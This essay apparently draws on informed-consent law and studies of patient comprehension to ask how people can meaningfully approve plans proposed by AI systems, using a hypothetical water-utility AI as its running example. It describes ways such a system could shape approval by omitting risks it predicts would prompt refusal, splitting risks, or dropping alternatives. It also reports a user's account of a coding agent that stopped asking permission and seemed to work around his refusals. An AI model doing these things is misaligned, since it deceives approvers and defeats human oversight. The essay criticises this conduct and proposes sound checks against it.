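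Whitaker had asked her surgeon about complications "incessantly", and the day before the operation she asked whether someone could cover her good eye to protect it. She never asked whether operating on one eye could affect the other, and some doctors thought that only this exact question would have called for a warning. The High Court found that view curious and held that a risk is also material if the doctor is aware, or should reasonably be aware, that this particular patient would be likely to attach significance to it. The UK Supreme Court adopted the same two-part test in *Montgomery*. It added that if patients have to ask specific questions, those who know least and most need information receive the least.

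The manager can also ask the water system for more information, but this protects her no better than it protected Whitaker. She can ask about pressure in the mains, but not about a chemical reaction she has never heard of.

The system has two years of the user's decisions and every question she asked, so it is better placed to know what would worry her than Rogers was to know what would worry his patient. If it can predict her concerns well, it should "reasonably be aware" of nearly all of them, and the second part of the Australian test would cover nearly everything she would want to know. Robinson's main reason for rejecting a subjective rule would then be much weaker.

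There are two reasons to keep the objective test as well. A system that looked only for the subjects the approver usually asks about would miss kinds of risk she has never faced. More seriously, a system that can predict which risks matter to her can also predict which ones would make her refuse. Spence and the doctor in *Montgomery* both made that prediction about their patients and gave it as a reason for not disclosing the risk.

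A sensible rule would let the system use its predictions to add risks to the summary but never to remove one that a reasonable manager would want to see. If the system predicts that mentioning a risk would change the manager's decision, the risk is almost certainly material. This rule would make the summary longer, but the system could keep it readable by using its predictions to decide which risks to put first.

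### One birth and three probabilities

Nadine Montgomery was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which makes large babies with broad shoulders more likely. In some of these births the baby's shoulders get stuck after the head comes out, an emergency called shoulder dystocia. Both sides in her case agreed that the risk for diabetic mothers was 9 to 10 percent. Her obstetrician, Dr. McLellan, did not mention this risk, although Montgomery had told her more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan testified that if she warned diabetic mothers about it, "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she thought was not in their interests.

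The baby's shoulders got stuck. McLellan took twelve minutes to free him, and the pressure on the umbilical cord deprived him of oxygen. He has cerebral palsy, and the delivery also paralyzed one of his arms. A planned caesarean would have avoided both injuries.

The Scottish courts ruled against Montgomery because they looked at the risk of grave injury to the baby, which was very small. When shoulder dystocia occurs in diabetic mothers, about 0.2 percent of babies suffer damage to the nerves of the arm. In fewer than 0.1 percent, the cord becomes trapped so badly that the baby suffers cerebral palsy or dies. If these figures apply only to births with shoulder dystocia, as the wording of the judgment suggests, the risk to a diabetic mother's baby at the start of labor was about 1 in 5,000 for nerve injury and below 1 in 10,000 for cerebral palsy or death from a trapped cord.

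The UK Supreme Court held that McLellan should have warned Montgomery about the risk of shoulder dystocia itself. Even if the baby is unharmed, the mother faces a frightening emergency. Midwives first force her knees up toward her shoulders, which frees the baby in about 70 percent of cases. If this fails, the doctor may push the baby's head back inside for an emergency caesarean, or cut through the joint at the front of the pelvis. About 11 percent of mothers bleed heavily afterwards, and 3.8 percent suffer the most severe kind of tear. Most women would consider a 9 to 10 percent chance of such an emergency significant, particularly when a planned caesarean carried an extremely small risk for the mother and almost none for the baby.

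All of these probabilities described the same birth, and all could have been accurate. Whether the risk seemed worth mentioning depended on which event the doctor or judge chose to name. The court's refusal to reduce materiality to percentages is partly a response to this. Lord Kerr and Lord Reed wrote that the significance of a risk also depends on how it would affect the patient's life, how much she wants the benefits of the treatment, and the alternatives and their risks.

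McLellan's own threshold had a similar weakness. She would have offered Montgomery a caesarean if she had expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kilograms, and she estimated 3.9. But she based the estimate on 38 weeks, although she had arranged to induce labor five days after that, and she admitted that an estimate for the induction date would have been over 4 kilograms. She also ignored the scan's 10 percent margin of error, because allowing for it would have meant caesareans for nearly all diabetic mothers. The baby weighed 4.25 kilograms.

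A system that writes a two-page summary for an approver has even more freedom to choose which event to name. Suppose the water system forecasts a 1 in 10 chance that low pressure in the eastern mains will force the manager to tell residents to boil their water, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that anyone becomes seriously ill. A summary that reports only the risk of serious illness is accurate, and she may well approve the plan without hesitation. If she also saw the chance of a boil-water notice, she might ask for a different schedule, because a notice would alarm the town and she would lose the board's confidence even if nobody fell ill.

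The system could also make a risk look smaller by splitting it into parts. Twenty separate ways of contaminating the water, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance, add up to a risk of about 1 percent, the same as the risk of paralysis in *Canterbury*. Robinson's point that risks may matter in combination applies here, so the summary should give her the total.

It would help if the summary had to give the earliest event that the manager would need to deal with and its likelihood, then list the worse things that could follow. This would still take some judgment, since her staff would also need to deal with a sticking valve. But it would be much harder to obscure a common emergency by describing only a rare catastrophe.

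### Silence for the patient's own good

Therapeutic privilege is an exception that allows a doctor to withhold a risk if disclosing it would harm the patient. Robinson accepted it for patients who would become so ill or distressed that they could not decide rationally, or whose treatment would suffer. Fear that the patient would refuse treatment the doctor thought necessary was not enough, he wrote, because the exception would then "devour the disclosure rule itself". The doctor must produce evidence that the exception applies. Spence had none, because his reasons were about patients in general and nothing suggested Canterbury was unusually fragile. Even when the exception applies, the doctor may have to tell a close relative instead.

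The UK Supreme Court was equally strict in *Montgomery*, holding that McLellan could not use the exception to stop patients from making an informed choice. In *Rogers*, Justice Gaudron would have narrowed it further. She would have allowed doctors to withhold information only in medical emergencies or when the patient's ability to receive, understand or evaluate it was in doubt.

There is little reason to give an AI system this privilege. The doctor's excuse rests on the patient's health, and the water manager is not ill. If she were too distressed to think clearly, the system should take the proposal to someone else with authority over the plant, as Robinson would have had the doctor turn to a relative. If the system could withhold risks for her own good, it alone would decide whether she needed protecting, and she would have no way of finding out that it had withheld them.

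### Liability only after harm

A patient can sue over a failure to warn only once the risk has come about, and she must also show that a prudent person would have refused the treatment if warned. Robinson preferred this test to the patient's own testimony because a patient who has already been harmed can only guess what she would have chosen beforehand, and bitterness may bias her guess.

This conflicts with Robinson's view, elsewhere in the opinion, that a patient may refuse treatment for any reason that appeals to her, because one who would have refused for an unusual reason cannot recover. British courts have been more willing to consider what the actual patient would have done. The Scottish judges had found that Montgomery would not have chosen a caesarean even if told of the very small risk of grave injury. The UK Supreme Court asked instead what she would have done if McLellan had told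 her about the risk of shoulder dystocia, and McLellan had testified that Montgomery would "no doubt" have requested a caesarean. So the choice of which event counted as the risk decided causation as well. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), the House of Lords had gone further and allowed a claim by a patient who would only have postponed her operation, and might later have accepted the same risk.

Most failures to warn have no legal consequence, even under a causation rule that is generous to patients. A surgeon who performed 200 operations like Whitaker's each year would expect to see one case of sympathetic ophthalmia in seventy years, so he could go his whole career without mentioning the risk and probably never face a claim. Lawsuits may also be a poor way to improve what doctors say. Hall (2024) quotes a commission that doubted whether litigation could foster a genuine dialogue between doctors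 and patients, and worried that trying would have harmful side effects.

Liability might work better for AI than for medicine in one respect. A company whose system advises thousands of utilities will encounter rare harms much sooner than a single surgeon will, so if it has to pay for them, it has a reason to make its summaries candid. But this only works for harms that the company can pay for and that leave people able to sue. Money would not undo the poisoning of a town, and there might be no useful remedy for irreversible damage on a larger scale. If approvers learn about an omission only after the harm has happened, they learn too late for the decisions in which disclosure matters most.

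The utility could instead check disclosure whether or not anything has gone wrong. A doctor's reasons for silence are mostly in his head, but the water system's full analysis is a document that reviewers can compare with the summary. The utility could pay them to check a sample of proposals, preferably before the manager approves them, for risks that the summary left out and a reasonable manager would have wanted to see. They would not need to prove injury or argue about what she would have chosen. This would be slow, and it would miss any risk the system had left out of the analysis itself. A second AI system could do this faster, though it might miss the same things as the first.

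### Who writes the list of alternatives

*Montgomery* also requires a doctor to tell the patient about reasonable alternative treatments, but left open who decides which alternatives are reasonable. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court left that decision to doctors.

Neil McCulloch was admitted twice to a Scottish hospital with chest pains. During the second stay, Dr. Labinjoh, a cardiologist, considered pericarditis, an inflammation of the tissue around the heart. Because the diagnosis was unclear and he told her he had no pain, she neither prescribed anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen nor discussed them with him. He died of a cardiac arrest the day after he went home. His family argued that she should have told him the drugs were an option. Some doctors would have prescribed them, but others supported her decision.

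The court gave the example of a patient with ten possible treatments. If the doctor judges that only four are reasonable, and a responsible body of medical opinion supports her, she need not mention the other six. She must describe all four, not only the one she prefers, with their benefits and material risks, and also the option of no treatment if that is reasonable. The family's lawyer objected that this would seriously weaken the patient's right to choose. The judges answered that deciding which treatments are suitable is a matter of medical skill. They also thought that a wider duty would force doctors to describe treatments they considered unsuitable, overload patients with information, and leave doctors unsure what a court might later call reasonable.

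These are good reasons for leaving out a treatment that would be dangerous for the patient, but they are weaker for a treatment that other responsible doctors would have offered. The court held that the doctor need not mention such a treatment even if she knows that others would offer it, although many patients would surely want to hear that doctors disagree, if only to get a second opinion. The rule also leaves a gap in *Montgomery*, where no responsible doctors had denied that a caesarean was a reasonable alternative. If some had, McLellan would still have had to disclose the risk of shoulder dystocia, but perhaps not the caesarean that would have avoided it.

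For the water manager, the list of alternatives may matter more than the list of risks, because a plan looks much better beside poor alternatives. The system proposed the new chemistry and the new pumping schedule together. She might want only the new chemistry, but she may not think to separate them if the summary presents a single plan. The system might also have dropped the option of replacing the eastern mains because it predicted that the board would not pay. Dropping it for that reason is a judgment about the town's priorities, not engineering, so even under *McCulloch* the system would have no special authority to make it.

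AI systems also lack the check that makes *McCulloch* tolerable. Labinjoh's judgment protected her only because other doctors, answerable for their own opinions, were willing to support it. When a system is much more capable than its reviewers, they cannot tell whether an option it discarded was unsuitable. Other copies of the same model would probably agree with it, but their agreement would not be the independent support the court had in mind.

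The manager could ask for the whole list, with one line on why the system rejected each option. In the court's example, this would add only six lines. She could not check every technical reason, but she would see which rejections rested on cost, politics or a guess about what she wanted, and she could judge those herself.

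## How much patients understand of what they sign

A candid summary and a full list of alternatives will help the water manager only if she understands them. For more than forty years, researchers have studied how much patients understand, usually by questioning them about a treatment or trial they have already agreed to.

In a 1980 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Barrie Cassileth and colleagues tested 200 cancer patients who had signed consent forms for treatment within the previous day. Only 60 percent understood the nature and purpose of the treatment, and only 55 percent could name even one major risk.

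### What trial participants know

Most of the research since then concerns clinical trials. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies covering 135 groups of 8 to 1,789 participants. In about a quarter of the groups, parents or guardians answered for a child. The analysis left out patients with cognitive problems and studies that had tried to improve understanding, so the results should reflect ordinary practice. The items it covered include randomization, in which chance decides which treatment each participant receives, and placebos, which are dummy treatments with no active ingredient.

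| What participants understood | Average share |
|---|---|
| That they could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| That they were taking part in research | 74.7% |
| That taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Could name at least one risk | 54.9% |
| Placebo | 53.3% |
| Randomization | 52.1% |

Participants best understood their right to withdraw, though about a quarter did not understand it. While 67 percent understood the risks, only 55 percent could name one, and the way researchers asked may explain part of the gap. Participants who answered in their own words were less likely to name a risk than those who chose from a list, and they did worse on the purpose of the study and their rights to refuse and withdraw. Tam and colleagues think open questions may measure understanding more accurately, because people can pick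 the right answer from a list without thinking much.

Understanding did not improve over thirty years, despite researchers' many attempts to improve consent. Perhaps people already understand as much as they ever will, trials have become harder to explain, or researchers have not tried hard enough. Tam and colleagues also say they may have had too little data to detect an improvement.

An average figure for how much patients understand doesn't mean very much, because understanding varies widely between studies and between groups of patients. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that had published their questionnaires. The share of participants who understood randomization ranged from 10 percent in one study to 96 percent of one group in another. Within a single malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 85 percent of urban participants understood that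 taking part was voluntary, compared with 21 percent of rural ones.

People also tend to overestimate their own understanding. In an Argentine study from the same review, 51 percent of 105 participants rated their knowledge of their trial as high, but only 14 percent scored high when researchers tested them. An approver who sincerely says she understands an AI's proposal may well be mistaken.

### Memory, understanding and the decision

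Pietrzykowski and Smilowska think that patients in ordinary care probably understand even less than trial participants, because researchers take more trouble to explain. That is plausible, but at least one study of ordinary surgery found good recall. For *Effect of informed consent on patients undergoing gastrointestinal surgery* (2018), Ray, Mehta and colleagues questioned patients at a Delhi hospital five days after their operations. Of the 414 who were well enough to answer, 94 percent fully recalled their diagnosis, 82 percent the operation and 56 percent the possible complications. The hospital used a simple two-page form, and a doctor explained it to the patient and a relative together, in English or Hindi.

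Ray and colleagues took this as evidence that most patients had understood. Nnabugwu, Ugwumba and colleagues (2017), in *Informed consent for clinical treatment in low-income setting*, likewise consider recall an acceptable way to assess understanding. But a patient may remember that the surgeon mentioned a leak without realizing that a leak could mean a second operation. She may also understand something well when she decides and forget it later. *Patient and Proxy Recall After Providing Written or Oral Informed Consent* (2022) describes a trial in Geneva whose participants had a median age of 83. Thirty days after consent, 32 percent of the patients, or of the relatives who had consented for them, did not know that the patient was in the trial, though some of them had surely known when they agreed.

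Letting people consult the form while they answer questions means they don't have to rely on memory, but their scores then depend partly on how well they can find things in it. In an Italian study that did this, about 97 percent of those who found the right passage correctly identified the benefits of the trial, compared with about 35 percent of those who didn't.

A quiz about a consent form doesn't test the patient's decision. She may be able to define a placebo and still badly misjudge whether a trial suits her, or she may fail the question on randomization and decide exactly as she would have with perfect knowledge. To test the decision, researchers would have to correct her understanding and see whether she chooses differently.

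*Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* (D'Abramo, Schildmann and Vollmann, 2015) describes an American study in which researchers asked people in genetic studies how widely they would share their data. Some could only agree to public release, while others could also decline it or choose restricted release. At first, 84 percent of participants chose public release. After researchers explained all the options to everyone, 53 percent chose it, a third chose restricted release and 14 percent chose no sharing. Some participants may have grown more cautious because researchers asked them twice. Even so, a quiz on the original form would not have revealed the problem, since a participant could have understood every word without learning that she had other choices. This gives the manager a further reason to insist on seeing the options that the water system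 rejected.

### Mistaken hopes of a cure

Patients can also be wrong about the main benefit they hope for from a treatment. For people whose lung or colorectal cancer has spread, chemotherapy can relieve symptoms and add weeks or months of life, but it does not cure the disease. *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (Weeks, Catalano and colleagues, 2012) studied 1,193 such patients in the United States. Dana-Farber Cancer Institute's *Advanced cancer patients overoptimistic about chemotherapy's ability to cure, study finds* reports that 69 percent of those with lung cancer and 81 percent of those with colorectal cancer did not understand that chemotherapy was not at all likely to cure them.

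The survey's wording probably makes these numbers look somewhat worse than they are. Science-Based Medicine's *expectations versus reality in science based oncology* lists the answers as "very likely", "somewhat likely", "a little likely", "not at all likely" and "don't know". The researchers apparently accepted only "not at all likely" as correct, so their count of mistaken patients would include those who thought they had a small chance as well as those who expected to recover.

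Later studies measured patients' expectations of a cure differently, and their results varied widely. In *Expectations concerning cancer treatment* (2024), 78 percent of patients with advanced lung cancer put the chance of a cure above 50 percent, while only about a fifth of their oncologists' ratings were that high. A multicenter Spanish study, *Clinicians’ and Advanced Cancer Patients’ Estimates of Treatment Efficacy and Toxicity* (2023), found that 74 percent of patients with advanced cancer misjudged whether treatment could cure them. The lowest figure comes from a small study, *Patients and family caregivers report high treatment expectations during palliative chemotherapy* (2021), in which 21 percent of patients and 36 percent of family caregivers believed at the first cycle that treatment would cure the cancer.

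It is unclear how many of these patients did not understand their doctors. *Accuracy of curability expectations in patients with gastrointestinal cancers* lists poor communication as one possible cause, but adds that patients may choose not to believe the prognosis or may use optimism to cope. A patient who ticks "somewhat likely" may know what her doctor thinks and be expressing a hope. Still, the belief probably affects patients' choices, since those who understand that their disease is incurable are more likely to receive palliative care, which aims at comfort.

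An approver can also be too hopeful. The water system forecasts savings of a fifth, and a manager under pressure from her board may want to believe the forecast. But she is not facing death, so she has much weaker reasons for optimism, and correcting her would not be cruel.

### Mistaking research for care

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues identified a different mistake, which they named the therapeutic misconception. According to *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*, they interviewed patients in randomized trials and found many who believed that someone had picked their medication because it was best for them personally, when it was assigned by chance. People with the therapeutic misconception do not see that research and ordinary treatment have different aims, and so assume that a study's procedures are there to help them. In Tam and colleagues' analysis, 62 percent of participants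 had no such misconceptions. Participants in phase I trials, which test a drug's safety and dose in small numbers of people, were more likely to have them than participants in later trials, although they were better informed about risks and their right to withdraw.

A patient who knows what a trial is for may still get the odds wrong. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* (2023) discusses the work of Horng and Grady, who call this error therapeutic misestimation. They think therapeutic misconception is always an ethical problem, whereas the importance of a misestimate depends on its size and on the patient. A violinist who badly underestimates the risk of nerve damage in her fingertips has a much more serious problem than most patients would with the same wrong estimate.

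Researchers have an interest in leaving the misconception uncorrected. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* (Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2017) reports that some people have worried that correcting it would make it harder to recruit participants. Nadine Montgomery's obstetrician had a similar reason for not warning her, which was that she might have asked for a caesarean.

The water manager could make the same mistake about the new disinfectant chemistry. The first town to use the added compound will produce data that the system's developer and other utilities would value. If the developer has trained or instructed the system to look for such a town, the proposal is partly an experiment. She might understand every risk in the summary and still assume that the system chose the compound only because it was best for her town. She should ask who else would benefit from what the utility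 learns, and the summary should include this even if she doesn't ask.

### What improves comprehension

*The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* (Colombo, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2021) summarizes 14 reviews of research on consent. One of them, from 2013, pooled trials and found that improved consent forms raised understanding by 1.73 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's scores vary) and longer discussions raised it by 0.53. Videos and other multimedia raised it by 0.30, but that gain could have been due to chance.

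If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 1.73 standard deviations would put the average person with an improved form ahead of about 96 percent of people with an ordinary one. This is hard to believe, because only 41 percent of the improved forms in that review produced a significant gain, compared with 50 percent of the longer discussions. An earlier review found that five of the six successful trials of improved forms were of limited quality. In a third review, of six studies with 1,620 participants, comprehension was lowest in the two studies that had changed the reading level of the form. The evidence for conversation shows smaller gains but is more consistent. The third review also found that conversation helped most when a member of the research team spent more time talking with each participant.

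The same review looked at teach-back, in which the professional asks people to explain the information in their own words and then corrects any mistakes. Of the six studies, the two that used teach-back or a similar method had the highest comprehension. The studies differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence at best that teach-back improves comprehension. Methods that quiz people and then give them feedback did well in all five trials in the earlier review, but participants may just have memorized the answers.

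Consent forms written for a particular operation have clearer benefits for hospitals than for patients. *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice* (Norvill, Bent and colleagues, 2024) covers 21 studies of such forms, most of which compared them with a generic, often handwritten one. The specific forms recorded the risks better, but randomized studies disagreed about whether patients understood or remembered more. In a study of 100 heart bypass patients, 82 percent of those who received the specific form understood the risks, compared with 10 percent of the others. In a trial of 70 hip replacement patients, those given the specific form recalled an average of 16 percent of the possible complications four weeks after surgery, compared with 13 percent for those without it, and 30 percent of patients could not recall any. Another study compared forms with recordings of the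 consultations and found that doctors and patients had discussed only about a third of what was on the forms, so a complete form is weak evidence that anyone explained its contents.

Decision aids, such as booklets or videos that set out the options and help patients think about what matters to them, have much more evidence behind them. Cochrane, an organization that evaluates medical evidence, combined 209 studies with 107,698 participants facing 71 different decisions in its 2024 review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*. According to *The Meaning of Screening* (2026), the review found that decision aids raised knowledge by about 12 points on a 100-point scale and made people nearly twice as likely to judge risks accurately, with no sign that they increased anxiety or regret. The studies compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general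 information or none at all, according to Cochrane's *decision aids help people who are facing health treatment or screening decisions*. Part of the gain may therefore come from giving people any information at all.

An AI system could easily use the more promising of these methods. Long conversations in a hospital take up a professional's time, but the water system could discuss its proposal with the manager for as long as she liked. It could also ask her to explain what will happen in the eastern mains each afternoon and what would make her stop the schedule. If she thought that low pressure meant only weaker showers, the system could tell her that it might also let dirty groundwater into the mains. This would help her understand the system's account of the plan, but it would not show whether that account was accurate or complete.

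### Approvers and their agents

Patients often fail to understand facts that fit in one short sentence, such as that they may leave a trial at any time. This is a reason to be cautious about asking people to approve AI actions that are much harder to explain, but it doesn't show how well they would do. Approvers should have an easier time than patients because they are usually healthy, many have relevant training, and they can improve with practice. A water manager already knows why pressure matters in a pipe, whereas few patients have heard of shoulder dystocia.

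Patients sign consent forms far less often than programmers approve an agent's actions, but people can come to see consent as routine even without that much repetition. In a 2021 study of dementia research, *Participants' Comprehension of the Informed Consent in an Epidemiological Study*, participants saw the consent process as a customary procedure with no alternative and felt they had to sign without asking questions.

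For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, about how well they understand the agents they work with. Of the survey respondents, 73.0 percent believed they fully understood their agents' behavior, yet 62.6 percent had doubts about whether agents were taking the actions they reported taking. Nearly half of the interviewees, who had more room to explain themselves, said they understood their agents only partly or not at all. They could follow what an agent produced, but many were unsure how it decided what to do or when to ask for permission.

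Only 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully. A third said they skimmed them, a fifth approved by default, and a third had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, and the Argentine trial participants show how wrong they can be. Salerno and colleagues did not test anyone's understanding. Anthropic's experiment, in which most testers approved a dangerous command, is better evidence of what people do, though it cannot show whether they misunderstood the command or never read it. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. When the agent overstepped, a person had usually approved the action.

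Practitioners told the researchers that they clicked through familiar requests because they were tired or had a deadline. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may not show what a person wants. The water system's two years of records are therefore a worse guide to the manager's preferences than they appear. If she approved forty small changes to the pumps on busy afternoons, the system should not infer that she wouldn't mind another. The questions she asked are probably better evidence, since people rarely ask questions by reflex.

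Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee was using OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several of its requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and he thought it had found a way around his refusals. A user who refuses a request may object only to the method and be happy for the agent to find another, or she may object to the result. If the manager refuses a request to lower the pressure in the eastern mains because she doesn't want it lowered, the system should not lower it by closing a valve upstream. When the system can't tell whether she objects to the method or the result, it should ask.

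The utility could test the manager's decisions more directly than a hospital can test a patient's. It would be wrong to give a patient a false account of her operation to see whether she noticed, but the utility can run drills. Its staff or an outside engineer could write practice proposals, some with a serious flaw that a careful reader of the summary could find. They could then see which ones she refuses. If she approved a schedule that plainly left part of the town without water for fighting fires, the utility would learn more than from a quiz. The system should not write the drills, since it might choose flaws she would easily catch.

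## Whether valid consent requires understanding

If the drills show that the water manager often approves plans she does not understand, it is doubtful that she authorized the new chemistry and pumping schedule, even though she clicked "approve." Philosophers have the same doubt about patients who do not understand what they consent to. If valid consent requires understanding, as the usual theory holds, doctors and researchers are wronging a great many people.

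### The argument from poor understanding

The argument has three premises:

1. Outside emergencies, a doctor may operate on an adult who can decide only if she gives valid consent, meaning consent that really does release him from his duty not to touch her.
2. Her consent is valid only if she understands what he has to tell her, including the purpose of the operation, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives.
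3. Many patients do not understand these things.

It follows that doctors often operate without valid consent, and the same reasoning applies to research.

The third premise is hard to dispute, since only about half of trial participants understand randomization. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, call the second premise the standard view and find it in all the major statements of research ethics, including the Nuremberg Code. On their charitable reading of these statements, a rough idea of the most common and most serious harms might be enough, but many participants would probably still lack even that.

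Yet hardly anyone acts as if the conclusion were true. Millum and Bromwich point out that if people did, we would expect an outcry, or at least a halt to research until every participant had been tested. In a 2019 study they describe, experts agreed on the facts that people must understand before joining a biobank, a store of samples and data for research. A third of potential participants still had not understood every fact after reviewing the information and retaking the test. For several of the facts, over 30 percent of the experts were then unwilling to exclude people who had not understood them. Many could not reconcile this with their own views about consent. The experts may have noticed that their standard was too high, or they may just have been reluctant to lose participants.

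Gutmann Koch (2024) would make doctors legally responsible for ensuring that patients understand the risks, benefits and alternatives. The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan thinks that enforcing such a rule in research would "imperil clinical research of considerable moral value and importance". If the same rule applied to AI, people could approve fewer of a system's plans as it became more capable, because they would understand fewer of them. The rule may be right for dangerous plans, but it would also block many safe and useful ones.

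### Faden and Beauchamp's reply

Faden and Beauchamp can answer that "valid" is ambiguous, because consent can satisfy a hospital's rules without being an autonomous authorization. They also require substantial rather than complete understanding, so fewer patients fail to meet their standard.

This does not settle whether a surgeon needs the patient's autonomous authorization or only consent that follows the rules. If he needs autonomous authorization, much surgery is wrongful even when the paperwork is in order. If following the rules is enough, it is unclear why the rules should matter so much. *Why effective consent presupposes autonomous authorisation* reports that some critics call informed consent a legal fiction, because the law treats anyone who has given legally valid consent as having chosen autonomously, whether or not she has.

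Miller and Wertheimer (2011), in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, object that requiring autonomous authorization harms people who want to join a study but understand less than the theory demands. The requirement prevents them from consenting even when taking part probably fits their preferences.

Faden and Beauchamp's reply helps even less with AI, where a click is enough to satisfy the rules.

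### Disclosure without comprehension

Sreenivasan denies that valid consent requires understanding. He thinks doctors and researchers have a duty to disclose information and obtain voluntary agreement, and that people have mistaken the hope that patients will understand for a requirement that they do. His argument covers trials that have passed independent review, are past the earliest phase of testing, and would be worth joining for the participant's own sake even if nobody else benefited. Understanding helps people protect their interests, but in these trials the participant's clinical interests are already protected, so her consent is valid even if she misjudges the risks.

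Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, replies that almost no trials are like this. Even a comparison of two standard treatments usually involves extra blood draws, scans or biopsies, which add risk and don't benefit the participant. In the few studies without such procedures, participants who think the study is designed for their benefit are roughly correct, so they don't have the misconception at issue.

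Sreenivasan's argument may work better for AI than for medicine. A coding agent often asks permission to do something harmless and easily reversible, such as listing the files in a folder. If an independent check has confirmed that the command is safe, it hardly matters whether the user understands it. The new water chemistry is more like Bromwich's trials, because it exposes the town to risks that the old treatment did not.

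Millum and Bromwich use two cases to separate disclosure from understanding. In the first, a researcher tells a volunteer about the drug risks she knows of and warns that there may be others. The drug has a further risk that nobody knows about yet. The volunteer understands what she tells him and agrees, and his consent seems valid. In the second case, she knows about the further risk and says nothing about it. His consent now seems invalid, although he understands exactly as much as he did in the first case, so the problem cannot be his understanding. Millum and Bromwich attribute the problem to the control she gains over his decision by choosing what he gets to consider.

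On their account, a researcher must tell a volunteer, in language he can follow, anything she knows that she has reason to think is relevant to his decision and that she judges he would reasonably expect to hear. He has to understand only that she is asking for his consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she proposes to do, so he can validly consent without understanding the risks.

Millum and Bromwich raise a hard case for their own view. Surgeons want to test a device by implanting it in Billy's brain. He stares out of the window while the doctor explains the trial, skims the form and asks nothing. He knows the surgeons will open his skull, so his consent may be valid. Millum and Bromwich agree that enrolling him still seems wrong, and explain this by a separate duty to help people decide well, which becomes stricter as the stakes rise. This is a large concession, because in the most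 dangerous cases the doctor must still make sure that the patient understands.

Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, thinks the minimal view may require too much. A person can apparently consent to a surprise without any idea of what it will be, so she may not need to understand even the basic nature of the act. But he thinks the view also requires too little, since consent is invalid if she gives it because she was in too poor a position to decide, however much or little the other party could have helped. On his view Billy's consent would probably be invalid. The doctor should stop and check either way.

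Applied to AI, the minimal view requires little of the approver and much of the system. A system that knows more has more to disclose, though the manager can't take in any more. Millum and Bromwich also think that researchers risk controlling people's decisions if they keep using explanations they know to be ineffective when better ones are available. A system that can predict which sentence the manager will misread has little excuse for leaving it in. Millum and Bromwich allow that a doctor may sometimes go ahead in good faith on an invalid consent if he has no reason to suspect a misunderstanding. But an agent has reason to suspect one if its logs show a user approving fifty requests within a second of each other.

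### Consent as a waiver

*Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), by Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, treats consent as a waiver. Standing norms forbid cutting people, drugging them or reading their records, and a patient who consents sets aside one such norm for a particular person and purpose. This seems to require less information, because she needs to know which norm she is setting aside but not everything that might follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Manson and O'Neill see consent as a defense against wrongs such as assault, deceit and coercion, and do not think every risk has to be disclosed or understood, provided that patients can easily get the information if they suspect abuse.

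Dougherty reads them as holding a more demanding view, on which consent depends on successful communication, so the patient must understand whatever the doctor has to disclose. If so, a waiver avoids the argument from poor understanding only to the extent that it reduces what the doctor has to disclose.

The encyclopedia's main objection is that the theory cannot explain why a doctor should try again when a patient has misunderstood an excellent explanation. Nobody has deceived or coerced her, but most of us think the doctor should at least try to correct the mistake. Defenders can add another duty to cover this, as Millum and Bromwich do in Billy's case.

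The idea of a waiver does help describe what someone has approved. Millum and Bromwich point out that a patient who lets a nurse "draw blood" has agreed to a thin needle in the arm and the loss of a small amount of blood, because that is what the request conveys in a clinic. The nurse could not justify taking two pints by quoting his words. Similarly, a water engineer who approves a pumping schedule would ordinarily assume that the alarms will stay as they are, so the system needed a separate waiver to reset them. The method works less well for the new treatment chemistry, since there are no settled expectations about what such a change includes.

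Access to information is a weak standard for valid consent to AI actions. A manager approving an AI's actions would look for abuse only if something made her suspicious, and a system far more capable than she is could probably avoid raising suspicion.

### The doctor's duty of loyalty

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or lawyer, holds power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Courts usually treat doctors as fiduciaries too. Steven Joffe and Robert Truog base informed consent partly on this role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a doctor who seeks consent honors the patient's trust.

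This suggests a different answer to the argument from poor understanding. A doctor has to act for the patient's good, so even a patient who understands little has some protection. The law can therefore reasonably require less understanding from her. The encyclopedia cites Joffe and Truog for a related explanation of why consent rules are stricter in research, where the investigator is hardly a fiduciary.

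But loyalty cannot be the whole basis of consent, because it would be wrong for a stranger to operate on someone without her permission even though he has no relationship with her to betray. The encyclopedia also notes that if obtaining consent is a fiduciary duty, one would expect doctors to have a stronger duty to obtain it than researchers do. Still, the fiduciary view could explain how a patient who understands little can sensibly agree to treatment, even if it doesn't explain all of consent.

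### Patients who would rather not know

Some patients do not want to know the risks of treatment. In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court accepted that patients may decline to hear about them, and that a doctor need not discuss them with a patient who makes this clear. This preference is probably common. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* describes a survey that asked the American public what "informed consent" meant. One of the most popular answers was that patients agree to let the doctor do whatever he thinks necessary or best.

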